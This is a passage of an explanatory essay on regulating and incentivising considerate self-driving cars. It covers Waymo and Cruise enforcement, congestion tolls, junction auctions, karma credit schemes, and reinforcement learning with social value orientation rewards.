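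As an invented example, suppose that a company could wait another month before returning to freeways, losing $5 million in business, and that the extra testing would cut the chance of a ban from 40% to 20%. If a ban would cost $40 million, waiting would save $8 million on average, so the company should wait. If the only penalty were a $115 ticket for each incursion, waiting would never be worthwhile. A permit restriction can therefore influence a company even when its cars lack the ability to drive correctly. That influence is limited, though. Waymo knew about the May incidents and the DMV's powers when it returned to freeways, and either it judged the risk acceptable or it believed the fault was cured.

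Apart from any deterrent effect, the November order works through what criminologists call incapacitation. A driverless car kept off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, however poor its software. Waymo had imposed much the same restriction on itself in May, but by its own account, a company committee then lifted it. Now the DMV decides when the cars return to freeways in California, so Waymo, which profits from an early return, no longer judges whether its own correction is good enough.

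A company that can't yet fix a fault in its software may still be able to prevent harm by changing when its cars operate. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop offering rides at school-run times, in a letter that cited 19 incidents. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied. Waymo had refused. It may not have known how to make every car stop correctly for every bus, but it could have kept its cars parked for those few hours a day, and a large enough penalty could have persuaded it to do so.

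### How much does a recall add?

A recall is usually less severe for a robotaxi company than it sounds. A carmaker that recalls a model has to find the owners, notify them and pay dealers to do the work. Waymo owns all of its cars and sends them new software, so it avoids that work and expense.

A recall may also come after the problem has been fixed. Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, over a collision in May. One of its cars had stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

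That record is still useful because it commits the company to a public description of the fault and the remedy, which a regulator can compare with what the cars do next. A recall puts more pressure on a company if someone makes that comparison. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 school-bus update had failed. It covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

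### The operators' reply

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less than human drivers do. Based on its own comparisons, it claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's independent analysis of federal data, which shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

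If the company is right, a restriction puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will switch to human drivers, who crash more often. This is a serious argument against suspending a whole fleet for a rare fault, but a weaker one against the freeway order, which lets the cars keep driving on other streets. An average over all miles is also weak evidence about closed lanes, where the people most at risk are road workers on foot. A fair comparison would require data on how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which they don't record.

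Another objection to heavy penalties is that they encourage companies to hide faults. An operator often learns of a fault from its own logs before anyone else does. If reporting the fault would cost the company *R* in lost business, and hiding it would cost *H* if discovered, with probability *q* of discovery, the company has a financial reason to report only if *q* × *H* is greater than *R*. This is Becker's condition applied to concealment. If reporting costs $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty for hiding the fault has to exceed $50 million. Punishing the fault itself more harshly raises *R*, which makes hiding it more tempting unless *q* or *H* also rises.

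### Cruise and the penalty for withholding information

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how large *H* can become. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, on grounds including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown DMV staff a video ending at the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept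 some regulators from seeing it properly, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging.

The fines that followed were small for a company of this size. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report, or about $2.1 million in total. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and never resumed them, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. General Motors blamed the cost and the competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason it quit.

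The dragging, like the closed-lane incursions, was a failure of ability, because the car had misjudged what kind of collision it had been in. But the employees chose what to tell regulators, and Becker's condition applies best to choices of that kind. Other operators had good reason to conclude that a regulator may forgive a bad manoeuvre more readily than an incomplete account of it.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates breaking traffic rules from concealing safety information more clearly than California does. When a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can order the company responsible to correct the problem or put right the harm, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime for which individuals can go to prison, and the maximum sentence is longer if the offence is linked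 to a death or serious injury. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. This combination penalises concealment heavily while giving companies less reason to fear being honest. It is still untested, because the government does not plan to bring the whole Act into force until the second half of 2027.

Regulators can also make concealment harder. Early in 2026, The Frisc described California's reporting rules as so tangled that it was hard to know whether Waymo was following them. The new rules require companies to report more, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The police notices also discourage concealment, since a company that fails to forward one knows that the officer who wrote it may remember it.

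### Paying the victims

Civil liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, also puts financial pressure on operators. California requires permit holders to prove they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had settled with the injured pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total of its fines.

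Unlike fines, liability payments grow with the harm, so a company has a reason to prevent the worst accidents even if no regulator has written a rule about them. But liability depends on someone having suffered a harm worth suing over. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, so the road workers who had to watch out for its cars probably have no claim.

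Inconsiderate driving is even harder to penalise. The driver on the ramp who waits 12 seconds because a robotaxi didn't give up 3 seconds has lost too little to sue over. The robotaxi usually hasn't broken a traffic law either, so the police have no violation to cite in a notice and NHTSA has no defect that would justify a recall.

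## Can the right of way be priced or earned?

Economists would say that the 12-second wait on the ramp has no price. If a choice harms other people, charging the chooser the value of that harm should leave only the choices that are worth more than the harm they do. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Arthur Pigou, who published it in 1920, and its application to traffic to William Vickrey in the 1960s.

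Pigou's best-known example, in its modern form, has two roads between the same two towns. The first always takes an hour. The second takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers using it, so 15 minutes if a quarter of them do and an hour if they all do. As long as anyone is still on the first road, the second is faster. Drivers therefore keep switching until everyone is on the second road and needs an hour. If they split evenly, half would need an hour and half would need 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes. No other split does better. When a fraction *x* takes the second road, the average time in hours is

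*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1,

which is lowest when *x* is one half.

Without a toll, the even split doesn't last, because any driver on the first road can save half an hour by switching. The switch slows each driver on the second road slightly, for a combined delay of half an hour. A toll worth half an hour, or $15 if drivers value their time at $30 an hour, charges the driver for that delay. The second road then takes 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, which equals the hour on the first road, so nobody gains by switching.

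The toll alone leaves every driver as well off as before. Half of them still spend an hour, and the other half spend 30 minutes and $15. The whole benefit is the revenue of $7.50 per driver, which equals the value of the 15 minutes saved on average. Drivers gain only if the authority spends that money on something they want, which may be one reason tolls are unpopular before they start.

A toll can work without a human driver, because a robotaxi's operator pays it and the routing software can add it to the cost of a route. An operator that ran every car on both roads would not need a toll, because all of the delay would fall on its own cars and it would save time by splitting them evenly.

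### What New York's toll did

Since January 5, 2025, New York has charged passenger cars $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. According to Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) figures in amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. Officials also reported that cars moved 4% faster on weekdays and buses 2.3% faster.

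Cook and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, found a larger effect in speed data from Google Maps. They used other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, and concluded that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. A before-and-after comparison would understate the effect if traffic was already getting slower. Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that drivers often use to reach it. The gain per trip was small there, but far more trips avoid the zone than enter it, so these gains made up most of the total benefit to drivers.

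Later figures are less consistent. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that even fewer vehicles were entering than in the first year, but that speeds had fallen by the city's measure, which tracks yellow taxis, and risen by the state's. The Google study is probably the best guide to the toll's own effect, because it tries to separate that effect from other influences on traffic.

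So a price can reduce traffic, but a flat charge for entering a zone has no effect on how a car behaves inside it. A car that has paid the $9 charge can always refuse to let other cars merge in lower Manhattan and pay nothing more.

Charging for each encounter would require a much cheaper way of collecting money. Drivers paid roughly $700 million in tolls in the first year, according to Streetsblog New York City's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026), while Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air* (2026) puts the MTA's revenue at a little over $550 million. Neither outlet explains the difference, but if it were all collection costs, they would take just under $2 of each $9 toll. That overhead is tolerable on a $9 toll but would far exceed a charge of a few cents.

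### Paying for a gap

A merge is worth a few cents. If time is worth $30 an hour, the 3 seconds the driver on the main road loses by yielding are worth 2.5 cents, and the 12 seconds the driver on the ramp saves are worth 10 cents. Any payment between those amounts leaves both drivers better off, and together they gain 7.5 cents.

If each payment carried a fixed fee of 30 cents, as a small card purchase can, the fee would be four times the gain. But fees need not prevent the trade, because two operators could keep a running tally and settle the difference once a month. If their cars traded 100,000 gaps in that month, a bank transfer costing $100 would add a tenth of a cent to each trade.

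Agreeing on a price is harder, because each side gains by misstating what its time is worth, and the cars have only a second or two to agree. A standard price of 6 cents would avoid haggling. The car on the main road would accept if its passenger's time were worth less than $72 an hour, and the car on the ramp would pay if its passenger's time were worth more than $18. But some worthwhile trades would fail. If both passengers valued their time at $15 an hour, the car on the ramp would refuse to pay, even though yielding would save its passenger four times as much time as the other passenger would lose.

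The cars would also have to be connected vehicles, which exchange messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Someone would have to verify that the seller had slowed down. Human drivers whose cars lacked the communication equipment could not buy or sell the right of way.

A deal between two cars can also delay the traffic behind them, and neither car has an incentive to count that delay. If slowing down delays the yielding car and three cars behind it by 3 seconds each, the total loss is 12 seconds and the merge saves no time overall. Paying cars to open gaps rewards them for closing those gaps first. A car that would have left room anyway could speed up as it approaches a ramp, then charge to reopen the gap. An operator could program a whole fleet to do this, so a rule would have to set who has priority by default and penalise cars that block on purpose.

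### Auctioning the junction

A junction with its own computer can solve some of these problems, because the computer controls which cars go. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) describes a system in which approaching cars book their crossing. Each car sends a request to the computer, called the intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into a grid of small squares, 24 by 24 in the paper's experiments, and simulates the car's path across it. If every square on that path is free when the car needs it, the manager confirms the booking. Otherwise it rejects the request and the car sends another later.

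The manager handles requests in the order they arrive. In simulations with only self-driving cars, this caused almost no delay, and the junction could handle several times as much traffic as one with traffic lights before queues grew without limit. Dresner and Stone then added lights for human drivers and let self-driving cars cross on red when the squares were free. Average delay fell as the share of human drivers fell, but it dropped sharply only when that share was below 10%, where giving a green light to one lane at a time became practical. In every simulation, all the self-driving cars kept to their bookings.

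Unlike first come, first served, an auction would take account of who is in a hurry. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) reviews several designs, including one in which the manager auctions the earliest crossing time among the cars at the front of each lane.

Some designs use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It therefore makes sense to bid what going first is worth to you. If that is 10 cents, bidding 15 changes the result only if the other car bids between 10 and 15, and then you pay more than going first is worth. Bidding 7 changes the result only if the other car bids between 7 and 10, and then you miss the chance to go first for less than 10 cents.

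The argument breaks down when there is a queue. If you are late for a flight but second in your lane, and the car ahead is in no hurry and bids nothing, the front car in the other lane wins with a bid of 8 cents. You can't overtake, so you can only get through sooner by paying for the car ahead. Censi and colleagues cite a 2013 design by Carlino, Boyles and Stone that lets every car in a lane add to the front car's bid.

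But suppose the car behind you is late as well, and getting through sooner is worth 20 cents to each of you. If you split the price of 8 cents, you each gain 16 cents. If only one of you pays, the payer gains 12 cents and the other gains 20. If neither pays, neither gains anything. This is a game of chicken, in which each car does best if the other one pays, so a car that bids honestly may be subsidising its neighbours.

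More elaborate auctions let cars bid on combinations of squares in the junction at specific times. These bids can match each car's needs more exactly, but as the number of cars grows, no known method can quickly find the winning combination in every case.

### Who can afford to be in a hurry?

The main objection to all of these schemes is that a bid in money measures wealth as well as urgency. If a nurse late for a shift will pay at a rate of $60 an hour and a banker on the way to lunch will pay $200, the banker goes first, although the nurse has more to lose. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to ride-hailing apps that raise fares at busy times, since the trips go to the people who can afford them. They argue that giving every driver the same number of tradable credits doesn't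 solve the problem, because wealthy drivers can buy more.

How serious this is depends on where the money goes. When one car buys a gap that another was entitled to keep, the poorer driver can refuse the offer or take the money. In an auction run by the junction, the poorer driver waits and receives nothing. New York's toll is easier to defend than such an auction because its revenue pays for public transport and, according to Streetsblog New York City, 90% of trips into the zone don't involve a car.

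A planner can also influence which routes cars take without using money, by changing how long they wait. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) starts from junctions where cars request a crossing, as in Dresner and Stone's system. The planner treats requests from cars on a crowded route as if they had arrived later, and requests from cars on a route it wants to fill as if they had arrived earlier. On Pigou's two roads, adding 15 minutes of waiting to the second and removing 15 minutes from the first would make both take 45 minutes at an even split. This works only if cars on the first road already spend at least 15 minutes waiting at junctions. If the planner could only add delay, it would have to add half an hour to the second road, and everyone would need an hour again. Unlike toll money, which can be used to benefit others, time spent waiting is lost.

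In simulations on a standard test network, the method closed up to 71% of the gap between the routes drivers choose for themselves and the best possible ones. But it treats all cars on a route alike, so it can't give the late nurse priority over the banker.

### Karma: yield now, go first later

Karma is meant to allocate the right of way without money. A car earns credits by giving way and spends them to go first, and nobody can buy them. Censi and colleagues proposed karma for self-driving cars because they rarely meet the same car twice and lack the good nature that leads people to let a stranger in a hurry go ahead.

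Each car has a balance of karma, which ranged from 0 to 12 in the simulations. When two cars meet at a junction, each sends a bid no larger than its balance. The higher bidder goes first and gives the karma it bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. The total amount of karma never changes. Each trip's urgency is private, so a car can exaggerate it, but doing so uses up karma that the car may need later.

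In an invented example, two cars, A and B, start with 6 karma each. A car that waits loses 1 point on an ordinary trip and 10 on an urgent one.

| Meeting | A bids | B bids | Goes first | Karma afterwards | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (urgent) | 1 | A | A 2, B 10 | 1 to B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | A 3, B 9 | 1 to A |
| 3 | 1 | 4 (urgent) | B | A 7, B 5 | 1 to A |
| 4 | 5 (urgent) | 4 (urgent) | A | A 2, B 10 | 10 to B |

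The four waits add up to 13 points, the lowest possible total. Tossing a coin each time would give 22 on average, and so would strictly taking turns. A gave way in the second and third meetings, which added 2 points to the total and earned A 5 karma. Without that karma, A would have had only 2 to bid in the fourth meeting, so it would have lost to B's bid of 4 and had to wait on an urgent trip. B left the last meeting with 10 karma, which it can use to bid against any car in the system.

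### How much should a car bid?

A car that bids too little waits when it is in a hurry, and a car that bids too much has nothing left for next time. In the model, a car with urgency *u* picks the bid *b* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*u* × (chance of waiting if it bids *b*) + *α* × (expected cost of later meetings, given the karma it has left).

The discount factor *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the car gives to the future. An urgent car bids everything it has if *α* is 0, and saves more the closer *α* is to 1.

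The best bid also depends on what other cars bid, so Elokda and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no car can do better by changing its own bidding rule. The equilibrium must also be stationary, meaning the share of cars with each balance stays the same over time. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. In one of their examples, cars could tell that an urgent trip was probably coming, such as a drive to the airport the next day, and those short of karma bid zero beforehand to save up for it.

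They also compare giving the payment to the car that yields, as in Censi and colleagues' version, with putting it into a common pool that the system shares out among all cars. The pool worked better at every discount factor they tried, because fewer cars ran out of karma when they needed it, though the difference was small when cars gave the future a lot of weight. But somebody has to run a pool, whereas direct payments could in principle work without a central authority.

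### Karma against a coin toss and an all-knowing planner

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods. In each encounter, a car had an even chance of being urgent. Waiting counted as a loss of 3 for an urgent car and 0 for any other, so a coin toss produces an average loss of 1.5 per encounter. A central planner who knew every car's urgency would make an urgent car wait only when both were urgent, which lowers the average loss to 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.85, cars that bid selfishly in equilibrium came very close to the planner's result without revealing their urgency. At discount factors above 0.4, they also spread the losses more evenly than a planner who looked only at urgency.

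The later simulations by Elokda and colleagues, which weighted waiting at 1 on most trips and 10 on rare urgent ones, had similar results. Karma was nearly as efficient as the planner and much fairer, both in how often each car went first and in how much each lost by waiting. Strict turn-taking shared the right of way most evenly but ignored urgency.

These results are for cars that bid perfectly, which people don't do. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people online, put them in groups of 20 and paired them at random for 50 rounds. Winning a round was worth 1 point when a player's need was low. When it was high, winning was worth 5 points in some groups and 9 in others. Need was high half the time in the 5-point groups and a quarter of the time in the 9-point groups. Players saw their own need and balance, but not their opponent's.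 The program pooled the karma payments and shared them out after every round.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than they would have under random allocation. The typical gain was about 5% in the groups with frequent, moderate needs and 9% in those with rare, pressing ones. Perfect allocation would have raised scores by about 33% and 50%, so the groups achieved roughly a sixth of the possible gain. The main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Even so, when the researchers ranked the players by gain and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation, only the bottom tenth did worse with karma. That tenth was largely people who had stopped playing, for whom the program bid zero.

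Self-driving cars should do better than this, since software can calculate a bid and doesn't get bored. Players whose bids were on average within one unit of the equilibrium gained almost as much as the theory predicted. But the passenger would have to give the software a good estimate of how urgent the trip is. A passenger who tells the app that every trip is urgent would make the same mistake as the players.

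The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American food banks, which bid "shares" for donated food. At the end of each day, the system redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks. Food banks have taken part actively, and donations have moved more freely as a result. But they are established organisations that return every day, which makes their setting close to ideal for karma and more orderly than traffic.

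### Hoarders, newcomers and cars that seldom compete

Hoarding is a modest problem. When Elokda and colleagues mixed patient cars (*α* = 0.99) with impatient ones (*α* = 0.7), the patient cars built up larger balances and went first somewhat more often. A small tax on karma largely removed the difference. It took 0.5 from a balance of 10 and 2 from a balance of 20, and returned the proceeds to everyone equally. Without a tax, when all the cars valued the future as much as the present, they bid only 1 when urgent and nothing otherwise. Many urgent cars then had no karma, and the right of way was no longer shared fairly. An upper limit on balances is a cruder remedy, because a car that has reached it earns nothing by yielding.

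A newcomer needs a starting balance, and neither of the two theoretical papers works out what it should be. If 250 new cars join 1,000 that hold 10 karma each, starting them at zero cuts the average to 8 and forces them to yield before they can compete. Starting them at 10 keeps the average steady, but an owner could spend the 10, abandon the account and open another. Tying each account to a vehicle registration would make this trick expensive. Sharing out a common pool creates a similar temptation, since an operator with 1,000 parked cars would collect 1,000 shares. The system could limit the shares to cars that have recently taken part in an encounter.

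Large fleets are a deeper problem, because the equilibrium assumes that each car is too small to influence the others. An operator with a fifth of the traffic could change what everyone else has to bid. It might also want to move karma from its empty cars to those with passengers, which would be efficient but would give its passengers an advantage over people in private cars.

Some people will find karma's treatment of unequal needs unfair. Elokda and colleagues studied a population in which most cars were urgent 10% of the time and one car in ten was urgent half of the time. A planner who always favoured urgency would let the needier cars go first in 68% of their meetings. With karma they went first in only 43.6%, slightly less often than the other cars, because they had to spread the same income over more urgent trips. This is a good defence against cars that merely claim to be urgent,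 but a bad result for somebody who drives to dialysis three times a week. The designers could give such people extra karma, but then someone would have to decide who qualifies, and ambulances would need priority outside the system.

Cars that rarely compete have the least reason to save karma. The discount factor *α* can be read as the chance that a car will have another contested meeting before it leaves the system. At 0.98 it can expect about 50 meetings, including the present one, and at 0.7 only about three. When cars paid each other directly and *α* was 0.7, many of them were short of karma when an urgent trip came. As *α* approached zero, one car ended up with all the karma and the rest went back to deciding by coin toss.

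A new scheme would start with the same problem. If 1% of cars took part, a private car with five contested encounters a day would meet another participant about once every 20 days. Across all traffic, only one encounter in 10,000 would be between two participants. Human drivers without the equipment also can't give karma, so a car would earn none by yielding to them. A scheme confined to robotaxis could therefore make them more willing to yield to one another without improving how they treat other road users.

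At the merge, karma would work much as intended if both cars took part. The car on the ramp stands to lose more time, so on equally urgent trips it would usually bid more and go first. If the bids didn't arrive in time, both cars would have to follow the ordinary rules. Karma also doesn't make the losing car slow down. The cars could reliably record the transfer of karma, but that record wouldn't show whether the losing car had opened the gap.

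### Why karma is not a reputation

A car spends karma whenever it goes first, whatever its reason, but it doesn't use up a good reputation by taking its turn. A considerate car that has just spent its whole balance getting a passenger to hospital has the same balance as one that never gives way. A full balance may only mean that the car has been parked while the pool paid out.

The two also suit different kinds of misconduct. Elokda and colleagues point out that earlier schemes, in which strangers punish anyone with a bad label, depend on recognising when somebody has broken the rules. Nobody can tell from outside whether a car that insisted on going first was in a hurry. Karma removes the need to know by limiting how often a car can insist. But a car that forces its way into a gap without bidding spends no karma, and other drivers can see what it did, so labels suit that case.

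## Can self-driving cars be trained to be considerate?

Prices and karma change the consequences of a choice but not the driving software. Engineers can also change the software by making considerate driving part of the score it learns from.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions score well by trying them. Suppose a simulated car on the main road repeatedly meets cars on the ramp and can either yield or keep going. It loses one point for each second of its own delay. The program estimates the score for each action. Both estimates start at 0, so at first it picks at random. Yielding delays the car by 3 seconds, so each time it yields it loses 3 points, and the estimate for yielding moves part of the way towards −3. Keeping going loses no points, so before long the car nearly always does that.

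Now suppose the engineers deduct 5 points for each refusal. If each refusal moves the car's estimate for refusing a tenth of the way towards −5, the estimate falls to −0.5 after one refusal and −0.95 after two, and eventually settles near −5. That is worse than the −3 for yielding, so the car learns to yield.

Real traffic has too many situations to list, so a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers, calculates the estimates. Adjusting those numbers after one merge also changes the estimates for similar merges. The estimates also include later rewards, with less weight, so a car can learn to brake now to avoid a crash several steps later.

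A driver who has never paid a fine may still slow down to avoid one, but a program learning by trial has to make the mistake, usually many times, to learn from a training penalty. Engineers therefore prefer to train it in simulation, where every offence can be caught. In Becker's terms *p* is 1, so a penalty of slightly more than 3 points is enough to outweigh a gain of 3 seconds. The penalty ends when training does, so a car on the road yields only because it learned to. The company that builds the car sets the training penalty, whereas a legislature or a city sets a fine.

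### How much should another driver's time count?

A flat deduction of 5 points is crude, because the car would give up 3 seconds even to save somebody half a second. A better reward depends on how much the others gain. Researchers often use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes. It is an angle, φ, and the reward is

cos φ × (own outcome) + sin φ × (others' outcome).

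In the merge, yielding changes the car's own outcome by −3 and the other driver's by +12, compared with refusing:

| Angle | Usual name | Score for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −10.6 |
| 0° | Egoistic | −3 |
| 14° | (no name) | about 0 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 6.4 |
| 90° | Altruistic | 12 |

The tangent of φ is the weight the car gives to others' outcomes relative to its own, so the earlier threshold of one quarter corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. At 45 degrees, the car gives others' time the same weight as its own.

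The answer depends on which other road users the engineers count. In the earlier case, where yielding saves no time overall, counting the three cars queuing behind raises the threshold for yielding to 45 degrees. A car set to 20 degrees would yield only if it ignored the queue.

A larger angle isn't always better. In the earlier game of chicken, a car rewarded only for the other's score never gains by going straight, so two such cars both swerve every time and score lower than they would by taking turns. At 45 degrees, both cars are rewarded most when one swerves and the other goes straight, but the angle doesn't determine which one swerves.

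Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, found that in a family of two-player games with smoothly varying actions, the players' equilibrium actions can grow without limit as they give more weight to each other's costs. A real car can only steer and brake so hard, so its actions would stay within limits. Still, two planners that each behave sensibly alone may behave badly together once both are considerate.

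### Estimating the angle in human drivers

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the angle to predict what human drivers would do. They first inferred from recorded traffic what drivers generally value. Then, for a range of angles, their program calculated how a driver with each angle would move, assuming that all drivers respond to one another as well as they can. The angle whose predicted path came closest to the driver's real path was the most likely.

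They tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The errors below are squared distances between predicted and actual positions, with the simplest method set to 1:

| What the prediction assumes | Error |
|---|---|
| Other cars keep to their lanes and don't react | 1.000 |
| Drivers react to one another but are all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the fixed angle that fits best | 0.821 |
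| Each driver's angle can change during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25% reduction in error, is based on comparing the last row of the table with the first. Some of that reduction comes from letting drivers react to one another. Adding a changing angle cuts the squared error by about 20% compared with the egoistic model, or roughly 11% if the error is measured as a distance. This improvement is useful but smaller than the headline figure.

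The angles also changed a lot over time. In one merge, the driver on the highway first looked egoistic, leaving too small a gap. A few seconds later the driver dropped back and looked more prosocial, then closed the gap after the other car had merged and looked egoistic again. The angle may therefore describe a driver's behaviour at that moment more than their personality. Merging drivers appeared more competitive than those already in the lane, but they have to push in when they are running out of ramp.

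A car also has little time to make the estimate. In a simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to interact strongly. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), Valiente, Toghi and colleagues think that inferring a stranger's preferences during a short encounter is almost impossible.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the use of an angle because it records only the ratio between two weights, so it can't separate a selfish driver, who cares a lot about himself and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. The paper also argues that drivers can't see one another's goals. A car can tell that the driver on the ramp wants to avoid a crash or a hard stop, but not that she is late for a flight. It is therefore easier to put the 12 seconds from the merge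 example in a formula than to measure them from another car.

### Training considerate cars in simulated traffic

Valiente and colleagues gave the self-driving cars an angle of their own and let them learn from experience how to deal with the people around them, without trying to estimate each human's angle.

In the simulations, four self-driving cars shared a highway with 18 simulated human drivers, one of whom had to merge or reach an exit. The self-driving cars could speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lanes to the left or right. The social part of their reward included the speed and safety of nearby vehicles, with closer ones counting for more, and a bonus when the merging or exiting driver succeeded. Training lasted 10,000 runs, during which the share of actions the cars chose at random fell from 100% to 5%.

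The researchers designed the traffic so that one considerate car could not solve the problem alone. One had to slow down and hold back the aggressive drivers behind it, while others sped up to make room. (The people held back might have a different word for this than "considerate".)

Cars with a well-chosen angle avoided more crashes and travelled further than egoistic ones, and their advantage grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. That makes sense, because polite humans would have let the merging driver in anyway. The best angle lay between egoism and pure altruism.

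The paper's most striking crash figures come from comparing the new design with the group's earlier altruistic designs. Among aggressive drivers, one earlier design crashed in 14.8% of runs, a later one in about 3%, and the new one in well under 1%. The new design includes a safety check that estimates the time to a collision and replaces any action that would bring one too close. During training, the car also receives a penalty for choosing such an action. Since the earlier designs were altruistic too, these figures are evidence for the safety check more than for altruism.

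How well the cars coped with unfamiliar drivers depended on which drivers they had trained with. Cars that trained among cautious drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe these cars had learned to rely on humans to make room. Cars that trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all types, coped much better with other drivers. Cars trained on merges could also handle exits, and those trained on exits could handle merges.

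However, the simulated human drivers all follow formulas. The aggressive ones leave a gap of half a second and will cut in even if the driver behind has to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can manage. None of the simulated drivers learn that the self-driving cars will make room for them, so the simulation can't show whether people would exploit those cars. In a related chapter, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), the same group warns that models of human drivers built without self-driving cars around may not be accurate once people encounter them.

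There is much less evidence from real roads. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites field experiments in which prototype cars coordinated lane changes in live traffic and helped human drivers to merge. These experiments show that cars can perform such manoeuvres, but not that they learned them from a social reward or would keep performing them in ordinary service. Dong and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and described work on socially compliant cars as sparse. *Learn2Drive* (2025) still reports a lack of systems that combine deep learning with social value orientation to control a car in real time.

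### Learning which route to take

A car can also be considerate in its choice of route. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tested this first on a toy network with 22 travellers and two roads. One road is shorter but ends at a yield sign. The other is slightly longer but has priority, so its cars hold up those on the short road. In one example, a single car on the priority road delayed another by 21 seconds.

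All 22 travellers were human drivers at first. Over 200 simulated days they settled on the short road, which is the best result for each driver and for the group. Ten of them then switched to self-driving cars, which had to learn the routes from scratch while the other 12 drivers kept their existing routes.

A selfish car's reward was minus its own travel time, while a socially aware car's reward also included its effect on everyone else's travel time. The researchers measured that effect by running the same day again without the car. This is close to a difference reward, which scores an agent by how much worse the whole system would have done without its action. They squeezed each effect into a range from −1 to 1, so delaying someone by 3 seconds counted almost as much as delaying them by 30, and gave the total a weight of 200.

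The selfish cars' trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds, depending on the learning algorithm, and those of the human drivers around them averaged 64 to 70. With the socially aware reward, the self-driving cars averaged 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. These figures are from runs without random variation in traffic, but adding it made little difference.

So everyone gained, including the passengers of the considerate cars. But Psarou and colleagues chose a network in which the selfish choice and the considerate one are the same. The selfish cars failed because ten programs were learning at once, and each kept changing the conditions the others were learning from. The social reward helped the cars find a route that was already in their own interest. This is a benefit, but it doesn't resolve a social dilemma, because the toy network doesn't contain one.

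The harder test used the road network of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the best routes for individual travellers differ from the best routes for the group. Ten of the 111 travellers were in self-driving cars. The socially aware reward cut total travel time from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, a saving of less than a twentieth of a second per traveller. The total under the selfish reward varied by more than that between runs. The ten self-driving cars saved 7.2 seconds in total, nearly all of it in one car, and four of them became slower. The other travellers lost about 2 seconds in total. After such short training, the result neither confirms nor rules out a useful effect.

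When the reward counted only the effect on other self-driving cars, those cars saved about 4 seconds in total and the other travellers lost between 4 and 5. The differences are again tiny, but it is worrying that the self-driving cars gained while others lost. Valiente and colleagues' reward also has separate terms for other self-driving cars and for humans, so an operator could easily give one more weight and the other less.

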